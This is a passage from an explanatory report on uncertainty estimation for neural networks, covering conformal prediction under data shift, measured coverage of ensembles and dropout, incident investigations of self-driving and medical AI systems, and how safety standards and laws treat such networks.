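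A Bayesian can make a statement about one patient because a prior and a likelihood supply the missing assumptions. The theorem is compatible with that statement, but it shows that the statement's reliability depends on those assumptions as well as on the data.

### When exchangeability fails

If a hospital calibrates on its old scanner and then buys a new one, the new scans are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scans. Coverage can also fail when the population changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predicted kidney disease with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Coverage fell from 97 per cent on the original data to between 22 and 25 per cent on records from another hospital database. Two of the models still gave a single diagnosis to at least 99 per cent of patients, and that diagnosis was wrong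 for about three quarters of patients.

Those two models, logistic regression and naive Bayes, are much simpler than deep networks, but a deep network would be no better protected, because the proof relies on the data and not on the model. The paper recommends monitoring coverage as an immediate warning of changed conditions, but an operator can calculate coverage only after the new patients' true diagnoses are known.

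Weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee under a known covariate shift. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, half of the calibration scans come from infants and half from adults, but only 5 per cent of patients in deployment are infants. Each infant's score therefore gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each adult's gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The threshold is the score below which 90 per cent of the total weight lies, counting the new patient's weight as if that patient's score were higher than all the others.

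This works if p(y|x) has not changed and the weights are correct. A hospital can find the proportion of infants by counting, but for a new camera it would have to estimate how much more or less likely each whole image has become. Because the weights are unequal, 1,000 scans in this example give about as much precision as 550 equally weighted ones.

For gradual change, a developer can give recent examples more weight, for instance by multiplying the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. Coverage is then at least

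1 − α − 2 Σ_i w_i ε_i

where w_i is the normalised weight of example i and ε_i measures how far the data have moved since then, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete one. If every ε_i is 0.05, a target of 90 per cent guarantees only about 80. Nobody knows these distances in advance, so the theorem justifies discounting old data but does not give an engineer a figure to rely on.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, brings the long-run share of misses to a target however the data change. It lowers the permitted miss rate a little after every miss, which makes the next prediction set larger, and raises it slightly after every success. With a typical step size of 0.005 and a target of 10 per cent, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within two percentage points of the target after 10,000 predictions. But misses can still cluster just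 after a sudden change. The method also has to receive the right answer soon after each prediction, which is realistic for a forecast of tomorrow's temperature but not for a tumour whose biopsy takes weeks.

### Coverage without a correction

Dropout, ensembles and variational inference have no such theorem, so their coverage has to be measured. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, built 95 per cent sets from the predictions in Ovadia and colleagues' experiments by adding classes, from most to least probable, until their total probability reached 95 per cent. They did not calibrate the sets on held-out data.

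On ordinary handwritten digits, every method's sets contained the right digit at least 99.7 per cent of the time. This mainly reflects how accurate the networks are on an easy task. Coverage fell sharply on digits rotated by between 15 and 180 degrees:

| Method | Digits per set, ordinary images | Digits per set, rotated images | Coverage, rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.03 | 1.75 | 47% |
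| One network, temperature scaling | 1.06 | 2.27 | 52% |
| Deep ensemble | 1.04 | 2.09 | 52% |
| Dropout at prediction time | 1.06 | 2.33 | 55% |
| Variational inference | 1.55 | 4.85 | 71% |

The prediction sets grew when the digits were harder to read, but not enough to maintain coverage. Variational inference had the best coverage partly because its sets included nearly half of the ten digits. The test is somewhat unfair, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. When CIFAR-10 photographs were shifted sideways, average coverage stayed between 92 and 98 per cent for every method.

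When networks predicted quantities, the 95 per cent intervals from some methods contained too few of the true values, even on data similar to the training data. Across nine datasets, the intervals contained between 91 and 98 per cent of the true values for variational inference, between 39 and 92 per cent for ensembles, and between 36 and 92 per cent for dropout. The ensemble intervals spanned the middle 95 per cent of the predictions of 40 networks, so they measured disagreement between the networks but not noise in the outcomes. Including that noise would have widened the intervals.

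Kompa and colleagues concluded that these methods are probably insufficient for high-stakes uses where conditions are likely to change. Conformal calibration would correct the failures on familiar data, where exchangeability holds, but it would correct the failures on rotated digits only if the calibration set also contained rotated digits.

### Passing hard cases to a person

A network can abstain instead of listing several answers. It answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the remaining cases to a person. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors among the network's answers but more work for the person.

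Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 scans wrong, and the hospital sends the 200 least confident scans to a doctor. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, about 20 of the errors go to the doctor and the network's error rate on the other 800 scans is still about 10 per cent. If confidence ranks the scans well enough that 70 of the errors go to the doctor, the rate falls to 3.75 per cent. If the network is highly confident in all 100 errors, none go to the doctor and the rate rises to 12.5 per cent. A doctor who errs on 5 per cent of the 200 referred scans also adds ten errors to the total.

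*Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* found both good and bad uncertainty rankings in networks that recognise hand gestures from the electrical activity of muscles. For each of 83 people, it tested a network trained on the others, then rejected the most uncertain half of that person's signals. The evidential network in the table is a single network trained to output the strength of its evidence for each class.

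| Method | Accuracy, all signals | Accuracy, more certain half |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 51.1% | 68.3% |
| Dropout at prediction time | 51.3% | 68.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 51.3% | 68.1% |
| Evidential network | 51.0% | 39.5% |

In this test, averaging over several sets of weights did not improve results, and the evidential network's error rate rose with its confidence. A developer therefore has to test the confidence ranking before relying on abstention.

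Held-out data can also provide a guarantee for the answers that remain. The earlier limit of 0.3 per cent for 1,000 scans without an error also applies to scans above the threshold if the developer fixed the threshold in advance. If the developer instead picks one of ten thresholds after seeing the results, dividing the permitted 5 per cent failure probability among the ten raises the limit to 0.53 per cent.

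If a network answers only when its conformal set contains a single diagnosis and abstains otherwise, 90 per cent coverage does not guarantee that 90 per cent of its answers are correct. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses and half of all scans get a set containing both. Those sets always include the correct diagnosis, so the single answers for the other half need to be right only 80 per cent of the time for overall coverage to reach 90 per cent.

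### The same correction for a Bayesian network

Conformal prediction works the same way on a Bayesian network as on a point-estimate network. Angelopoulos and Bates use the posterior's averaged prediction to calculate the score and set the threshold on held-out data. If the Bayesian model is right, the resulting prediction sets are the smallest on average of any conformal method with the same coverage. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, though the sets may then be larger than necessary.

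Melev and Kauermann tried a similar correction in their simulated regression, where the uncorrected 90 per cent Bayesian intervals had always fallen short of 90 per cent coverage. They widened the intervals until these contained 90 per cent of 30 held-out observations. This restored coverage for priors centred between −5 and 5. For priors further from the truth, coverage still fell short, because the true values were so improbable under the posterior that its samples never reached them. A conformal score based on distance from the prediction would avoid this problem, because its threshold can be as large as necessary.

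With exchangeable held-out data, a point-estimate network can therefore have a coverage guarantee that a posterior alone lacks, so the claim that such networks cannot provide reliable uncertainty is too broad. A Bayesian network needs the same data and the same kind of threshold to meet the same coverage target. A posterior can still be worth the extra computation if it makes the prediction sets smaller or ranks the hard cases better, and a developer can measure both on held-out examples.

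## Have these faults caused harm in systems in use?

Papers on Bayesian deep learning often begin with the example of a fatal car crash. To show that an overconfident network caused the crash, an investigator would have to know the network's output at the time, its confidence in that output, and whether the car would have acted differently had the confidence been lower. Crash investigators usually know only part of this. Medical studies tend to measure results for a whole hospital or screening programme, not the causes of each output.

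### The white trailer in Florida

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S ran under the side of a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) opens with this crash and attributes it to a perception system that confused the white trailer with bright sky. It argues that the car might have avoided the crash if the system had been able to assign high uncertainty to its mistake.

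The explanation that the trailer was hard to see against the sky came from Tesla. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tesla confirms first 'Autopilot' death after Model S slams into tractor trailer* quotes the company's statement that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer "against a brightly lit sky". DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) restates this as the camera failing to distinguish the trailer from the sky. Neither article contains evidence about a network's confidence.

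The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, could not provide that evidence either. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), found no record that the car had identified the truck. The images investigators recovered from the camera showed an earlier, unrelated event. A witness said sun glare was not a problem.

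The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2017), reported that the car's emergency braking needed the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's software recognised vehicles using a large dataset of images of their rears, and the side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that dataset. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed had a system up to model year 2016 that was designed to brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes avoided a crash in most of the rear-end tests, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing or turning across its path.

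The trailer was therefore an unfamiliar input, but overconfidence was not necessarily the cause. A network trained to find the rears of vehicles can correctly classify a trailer's side as something else, and all the plausible sets of weights might give the same result. Greater uncertainty could also have made braking less likely, because a car that brakes only when its network detects an obstacle with high confidence will brake less often if that confidence falls. Uncertainty would have helped only if the designers had also programmed the car to slow down or warn the driver when uncertainty was high, and accepted the false alarms.

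The car's driver had time to act, since the NTSB calculated from the car's speed and the line of sight that each driver could have seen the other for up to 10.4 seconds. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long on a road where the manual did not recommend using Autopilot. NHTSA found no defect.

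Tesla tightened its warnings to inattentive drivers after the crash and soon replaced its supplier's camera software with its own. But NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar crash in March 2019, when a Tesla Model 3 struck a semitrailer crossing another Florida highway. Tesla's software had failed on the same kind of obstacle as its supplier's, so the problem was probably not limited to one set of trained weights.

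### A pedestrian with changing labels

The record is much fuller for the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and its radar had detected her in good time. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the system's classification and predicted path for her at each stage:

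| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
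| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. It then assumed, for example, that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

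The system did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to intervene. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

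Better tracking could have made a difference well before that. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour) needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The car was about 50 metres away when the system first labelled her a bicycle. If the system had kept her earlier positions and predicted her path correctly at that moment, the car would have had just enough room to stop.

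The NTSB's timeline gives only the label at each moment, without its probability, so it doesn't show whether the classifier was overconfident. But the changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, and the software that predicted her path made poor use of it. The system could have detected that an object was moving towards the car's lane without settling whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. In 2017 Rowan McAllister and colleagues had argued for Bayesian deep learning in cars partly because each component should pass its uncertainty on to the next. The crash in Tempe supports that principle. A better-calibrated classifier might not have helped, though, if the next component had still discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed.

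Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

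Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and eventually removed the braking delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber had changed several parts of the system, the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better recognition.

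### Stationary vehicles, darkness and glare

Later federal investigations are more relevant to the criticism that networks fail when conditions get worse. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two fatal collisions, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es struck stationary vehicles at highway speed. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but leaves them responsible for spotting hazards.

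In January 2025 NHTSA escalated its own investigation of BlueCruise, which covered about 129,000 cars. The agency had found that the system had limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at highway speed and in the dark. It also found that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to reported stationary objects at 62 miles an hour or more, to avoid braking for false detections. As in Tempe, weak perception and a deliberate decision to ignore some of its output could both contribute to a crash. At those speeds, the cruise control would not have braked for a stationary car even if the detection had been perfectly calibrated.

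In October 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation, into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. This is close to asking whether the system becomes less confident when its cameras have a poor view, but opening an investigation does not establish that it failed to do so.

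NHTSA analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Collision warnings sounded in most of them immediately before impact, and emergency braking activated in about half. The cars had evidently detected many of the obstacles by then, but the warnings don't show what the networks' outputs were a few seconds earlier, when braking could have prevented the crash.

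### Rejected retinas and missed sepsis

Google developed a neural network that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. It caused trouble in Thai clinics by rejecting many of the photographs. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied its use in 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019. During the first six months, the system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Some nurses were taking photographs in rooms they could not darken, which made the images worse than the ones the system was built for.

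Critics of overconfident networks want a system to refuse to grade a dark photograph, but these refusals caused problems for patients and nurses. The clinics' procedure was to refer patients with ungradable images to a specialist, which could mean taking time off work and travelling to another hospital. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images that they thought they could read. The study documented extra work, delays and unnecessary referrals, but it did not show that anyone lost their sight because the network was wrong.

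Later results from Thailand were better. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on 7,651 patients screened in the national programme. The system detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the retina specialists who reviewed the images. Its specificity, the share of patients without such disease whom it correctly cleared, was 95 per cent, about the same as theirs. The system could therefore be accurate on the images it accepted but difficult to use in a badly lit room.

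The Epic sepsis model is another often-cited example of medical AI failing in practice. Epic Systems supplies electronic record software to many American hospitals, and its model warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis but raised an alert for 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis or went on to develop it.

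This model was a penalised logistic regression, not a deep network. It adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. With so many records and comparatively few weights, a posterior over the weights would have been narrow, and averaging over it would have changed the predictions very little. The failure therefore shows that a model can lose much of its value in a new hospital even if it isn't deep and there is little uncertainty about its weights.

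Some of the model's accuracy may have come from what doctors already suspected. Their orders for tests and drugs can reveal those suspicions, much as surgical ink revealed which skin lesions looked cancerous. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised a possible infection, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Neither study measured whether the alerts harmed or helped patients. Epic objected to the 2021 findings, partly because hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it.

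### Fewer crashes and more cancers found

Good safety records need as much scrutiny as failures. After the 2016 crash, Tesla said this was the first known death in 130 million miles of Autopilot driving, and that this was a safer record than the average for human drivers. One death is too little data to support that comparison. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so the true rate could have been nearly four times the American average of 1.09. Most of the Autopilot miles were also driven on motorways and similar roads, which are safer per mile than others, and the drivers were supposed to intervene.

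Waymo's record is more informative because its taxis have no driver. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They compared the crashes Waymo had to report to NHTSA with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road, adjusting for injuries that people don't report.

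Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo. The result for intersections matters because the Tesla in Florida had not been designed to handle crossing traffic. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar, drives in areas it has mapped in detail, and can call on remote staff for advice.

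The comparison therefore covers Waymo's whole service, including the places and weather in which it chooses to drive, and cannot isolate the quality of its networks. It also provides little evidence about deaths, because at the average American rate one would expect only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, far too few to show a difference. Despite the low average, the software also had particular weaknesses. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Nobody was hurt, but a human driver would normally have seen and avoided these obstacles.

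The strongest evidence in medicine comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial whose early results showed more cancers detected and less work for radiologists. The trial assigned women to its two groups at random, which makes the comparison fairer than one between a taxi fleet and ordinary drivers. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and the usual two read those that scored 10.

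In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported results for all of the nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists with the software found 338 cancers, and those without it found 262. False positive rates were similar, at 1.5 per cent with the software and 1.4 per cent without it. Finding more cancers is not necessarily better, because some would never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include tumours that the earlier screening missed.

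Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the trial's interval cancer results in *The Lancet* in 2026. The group screened with software support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the group screened without it had 1.76. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it narrowly did so. The best estimate is a 12 per cent reduction, but the trial did not establish that the software reduces interval cancers.

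MASAI shows that the network's score was good enough to decide which examinations needed a second reader. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that the network could safely clear women on its own. Laboratory studies often find that a network's confidence ranks hard cases badly, but in MASAI the ranking worked in a real screening programme. The radiologists in the trial were fairly experienced, so the result may not carry over to clinics with less experienced ones.

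### What the records leave out

None of this is a controlled comparison between a point-estimate network and a Bayesian one, and outsiders often can't tell which kind a company uses. Google's retinal network is a partial exception, because the version Varun Gulshan and colleagues introduced in a 2016 paper was an ensemble that averaged the outputs of ten networks. Averaging could reduce arbitrary differences between networks, but it could not fix poor lighting in a Thai clinic.

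Cars have less time to make predictions. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review by researchers at Bosch Car Multimedia, calls full ensembles impractical for real-time driving. It describes a substitute that needs less computation, in which several output branches share most of one network and each is trained to imitate one member of an ensemble. Disagreement between the branches can then replace disagreement between networks. The review does not show that any car on sale works this way. Tesla has described its own "HydraNet", a name that researchers also use for such designs. However, its branches perform different tasks, such as finding lanes and recognising traffic lights, so they do not provide several predictions about the same object.

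Incident reports also give a biased sample. Investigators examine fatal crashes, but nobody writes a report when low confidence makes a car slow down harmlessly, so counting crashes alone would exaggerate how often networks fail. Counting only uneventful trips can hide failures in rare situations. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Those trips could show that the software usually coped with that road, but they may have included almost no pedestrians crossing with a bicycle in the dark, so they could not show that it would handle one.

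Even when investigators have a car's data, they may depend on the company to explain it. In the Florida case, no commercial tool could read the car's records, so the NTSB had to rely on Tesla's software to retrieve and interpret them. Investigators could better judge whether a Bayesian approach would have helped if the recorder stored the raw sensor data and the probability of every label. Engineers could then replay the last seconds before a crash through several networks trained from different random seeds. If the networks disagreed about the object ahead, an ensemble might have given a useful warning. If they all made the same confident mistake, the cause would more likely lie in the training data, sensors or design they shared.

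## What do safety standards and laws require of such a network?

Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Safety engineers try to find such omissions before a car reaches the road. Their methods were developed for brakes, wiring and ordinary software, and depend on knowing what each part is for.

### From a hazard to a line of code

Under ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, engineers first list the hazards of the whole vehicle, such as emergency braking that fails when someone steps into the road. They rate each hazard by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could still avoid the harm. The rating sets an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work.

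For each hazard, the engineers set a safety goal, design an architecture to achieve it and derive requirements for the components. For example, the camera software might have to report a pedestrian 40 metres ahead within 0.2 seconds. A programmer writes code to meet that requirement, and others review and test it. An auditor can then trace any hazard to the code and tests that deal with it.

Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, point out that safety is a property of the system. A car can be safe or unsafe, but a network is only one small part of it, so no training method, Bayesian or otherwise, can make a network safe by itself.

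### Where learned weights break the chain

Developers can't completely define the requirement to report pedestrians in terms of pixels, so they replace it with labelled examples. No one can identify the weights that recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, either. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) compares a network with a car. Engineers know what a car's battery, motor and tyres do and can test each separately, but a network has no such meaningful parts, and adding a spare layer doesn't make it safer.

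The usual measures of thorough testing are also uninformative for neural networks. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. In ordinary software, a line that handles a rare case runs only when a test includes that case. A network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so testing it on a single photograph can run nearly every line without showing whether the network recognises pedestrians.

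Standards also treat software failures differently from hardware failures. A chip may fail at random, so engineers estimate how often it will fail. Ordinary software fails systematically, meaning that the same input in the same state produces the same failure. Engineers are expected to fix the failures they find, so the standards prescribe careful development instead of an acceptable failure rate. A network with fixed weights also gives the same output for the same image, but it may stop detecting a pedestrian who moves slightly to one side, and nobody can predict when. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that this resembles random hardware failure. Errors are also harder to fix than in ordinary software, because retraining changes weights that the network uses for other images.

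A Bayesian posterior does not restore traceability, because an auditor can't trace a distribution over weights to a hazard any more easily than a single set of weights.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. For example, NHTSA found no defect in the Tesla that drove under a trailer in Florida, but the car's emergency braking had not been designed for crossing traffic. ISO 21448 requires developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and to search for unknown ones. Most of the six faults fall under this standard, because an overconfident network carries out its calculations correctly.

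*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. ISO concluded that it could not set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk because uses vary widely and the technology changes fast. Manufacturers instead have to write an assurance argument, or safety case, for each project.

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. To claim that a car's pedestrian detection is safe enough on city streets in daylight, a manufacturer might have to show that the training images cover those streets, that the measured error rate is low enough, and that the car detects when it gets dark. The manufacturer also has to explain why the evidence is sufficient. An assessor might accept the error rate but object that the test images included hardly any children.

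The specification includes guidance on deriving requirements to manage uncertainty, choosing metrics and thresholds, and retraining a system after release. It is not restricted to particular AI methods, so a manufacturer can use a point-estimate network, an ensemble or a Bayesian network. As a "publicly available specification", it has a lower status than an international standard, and ISO lists it as due for revision. None of the three documents is a law, but manufacturers use them as evidence that they followed good practice.

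### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed guidance. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under their oversight. An applicant first defines the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a network that finds the runway during landing, these might include distance, height, visibility and time of day. The domain determines what training data the developer needs and what the aircraft must monitor in flight.

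EASA asks applicants to list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as aleatoric or epistemic. Applicants should reduce aleatoric uncertainty as far as practicable and account for the rest in the safety assessment. EASA treats epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the training data don't cover the operating domain adequately, or that the domain needs a better definition. It expects applicants to deal with this uncertainty before approval, through better data and testing. A Bayesian network would instead estimate it for each new image. An applicant could use that estimate in a monitor, but would still have to address gaps in the training data.

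The guidance also covers generalisation. If a runway detector errs on 0.8 per cent of its training images, and a generalisation bound allows another 0.4 percentage points on new ones, the safety assessment has to assume an error rate of 1.2 per cent. EASA accepts bounds based on the model's complexity or on evaluation data, but complexity bounds on large networks are usually too loose to be useful here. EASA also warns that such error rates are averages, and suggests looking for parts of the operating domain where errors are more common. The developer can then restrict the system's use there or add other protection.

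Under the 2024 paper, EASA would not at first accept machine learning in components at the two highest assurance levels, which are for functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It cited limited experience in service and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the most demanding objectives. The restriction applies whether a network uses one set of weights or many.

The guidance is not yet binding regulation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2026). In June 2026 EASA published a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without a person present, and accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

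### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers report performance separately for relevant groups of patients and include confidence intervals. An interval of 88 to 94 per cent around a sensitivity of 91 per cent, for example, describes uncertainty about the network's measured performance. A doctor can't use it to judge how uncertain the network's output is for one scan.

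The draft also recommends that manufacturers explain how they trained the model, including any use of ensembles and any calibration of its outputs. Reviewers can use this information to question a confidence score, but the draft does not require calibration or favour a particular method. Even final FDA guidance is only a set of recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another way to show that a device is safe and effective.

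A retrained network may behave differently from the one the FDA reviewed. US law allows a manufacturer to have planned changes authorised in advance. For example, a plan might permit retraining on images from a new scanner if the updated network passes specified tests.

### The European AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples.

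The article does not specify what level is "appropriate", mention calibration, or require an uncertainty estimate with each output. A provider could meet the duty to declare accuracy with a single percentage from a held-out test.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements directly to many medical devices. It affects cars and aircraft only indirectly, because lawmakers must take the requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. EASA's 2025 proposal responds to that duty.

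The high-risk requirements were due to take effect in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). As of October 2026, Article 15 is law, but providers do not yet have to comply with it.

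### How the rules address the six faults

The rules address each of the six faults, though some do so only through guidance or a draft:

| Fault | Example of a requirement or recommendation | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated confidence | Explain any calibration of the model's outputs | FDA draft guidance |
| Failure on unfamiliar inputs | Detect inputs outside the operating domain and keep operation safe | Aviation guidance |
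| Sensitivity to changed conditions | Collect data in service and check that design assumptions still hold | Aviation guidance |
| Vulnerability to adversarial inputs | Take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, where appropriate | AI Act, Article 15 |
| Poor interpretability | Give engineers, investigators and users explanations suited to their needs | Aviation guidance |
| Weak theory of generalisation | Add a safety margin for the difference between training and new data | Aviation guidance |

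The requirements are weakest for calibration. The aviation guidance calls for an analysis of where uncertainty comes from, and the road-vehicle specification calls for requirements to manage it. Neither requires every system to give a probability for each prediction in order to be approved. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* recommends that regulators adopt a common statistical framework with requirements for quantifying uncertainty.

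None of these rules requires a Bayesian method. A developer who uses one must still supply the same evidence about errors, operating conditions and failures as the developer of a point-estimate network.

### A network that need not be trusted alone

Nobody can fully verify a large network, so engineers build a system that can tolerate some of the network's mistakes. They restrict where and when the network operates, monitor it while it runs, and provide a simpler fallback. A delivery robot, for example, might use its network only on mapped pavements in daylight, and stop when a monitor detects darkness or a blocked camera.

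An aircraft can easily check whether its height and speed are within the permitted range. EASA notes that it is much harder to tell whether a camera image lies inside the operating domain, and suggests out-of-distribution detectors as one possibility. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, similarly recommend that an aircraft using a vision system for landing check that conditions match those in the training data.

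Even inside its domain, a network can make mistakes. Aravantinos and Schlicht propose using uncertainty estimates to detect these, much as diagnostic circuits detect faults in hardware. The engineer has three tasks:

1. List the faults that matter, such as a missed pedestrian or a car mistaken for a pedestrian. A single overall accuracy score is too coarse, because these faults have different consequences.
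2. Choose a threshold of uncertainty above which the system assumes that a fault has occurred.
3. Decide how the system should respond, for instance by slowing down or relying on another sensor.

Two networks may report uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.4 for the same pedestrian, and there is no correct value to compare them with. Aravantinos and Schlicht note that drawing several sets of weights does not solve this problem, because the spread comes from the networks themselves and not from repeated observations of the world. They instead recommend measuring diagnostic coverage, the share of actual faults that the monitor detects. On this view, averaging over weights supports a safety case to the extent that it helps the monitor catch more of the listed faults without too many false alarms or too much delay.

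### The monitor's own mistakes

If a network has a fault rate f and the monitor's coverage is c, the rate of undetected faults is

f × (1 − c)

Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor detects 90 per cent of these misses. The network then misses one pedestrian in 10,000 without a warning. If the fallback also fails in one of every 20 cases passed to it, the whole system fails for about 1.45 pedestrians in 10,000.

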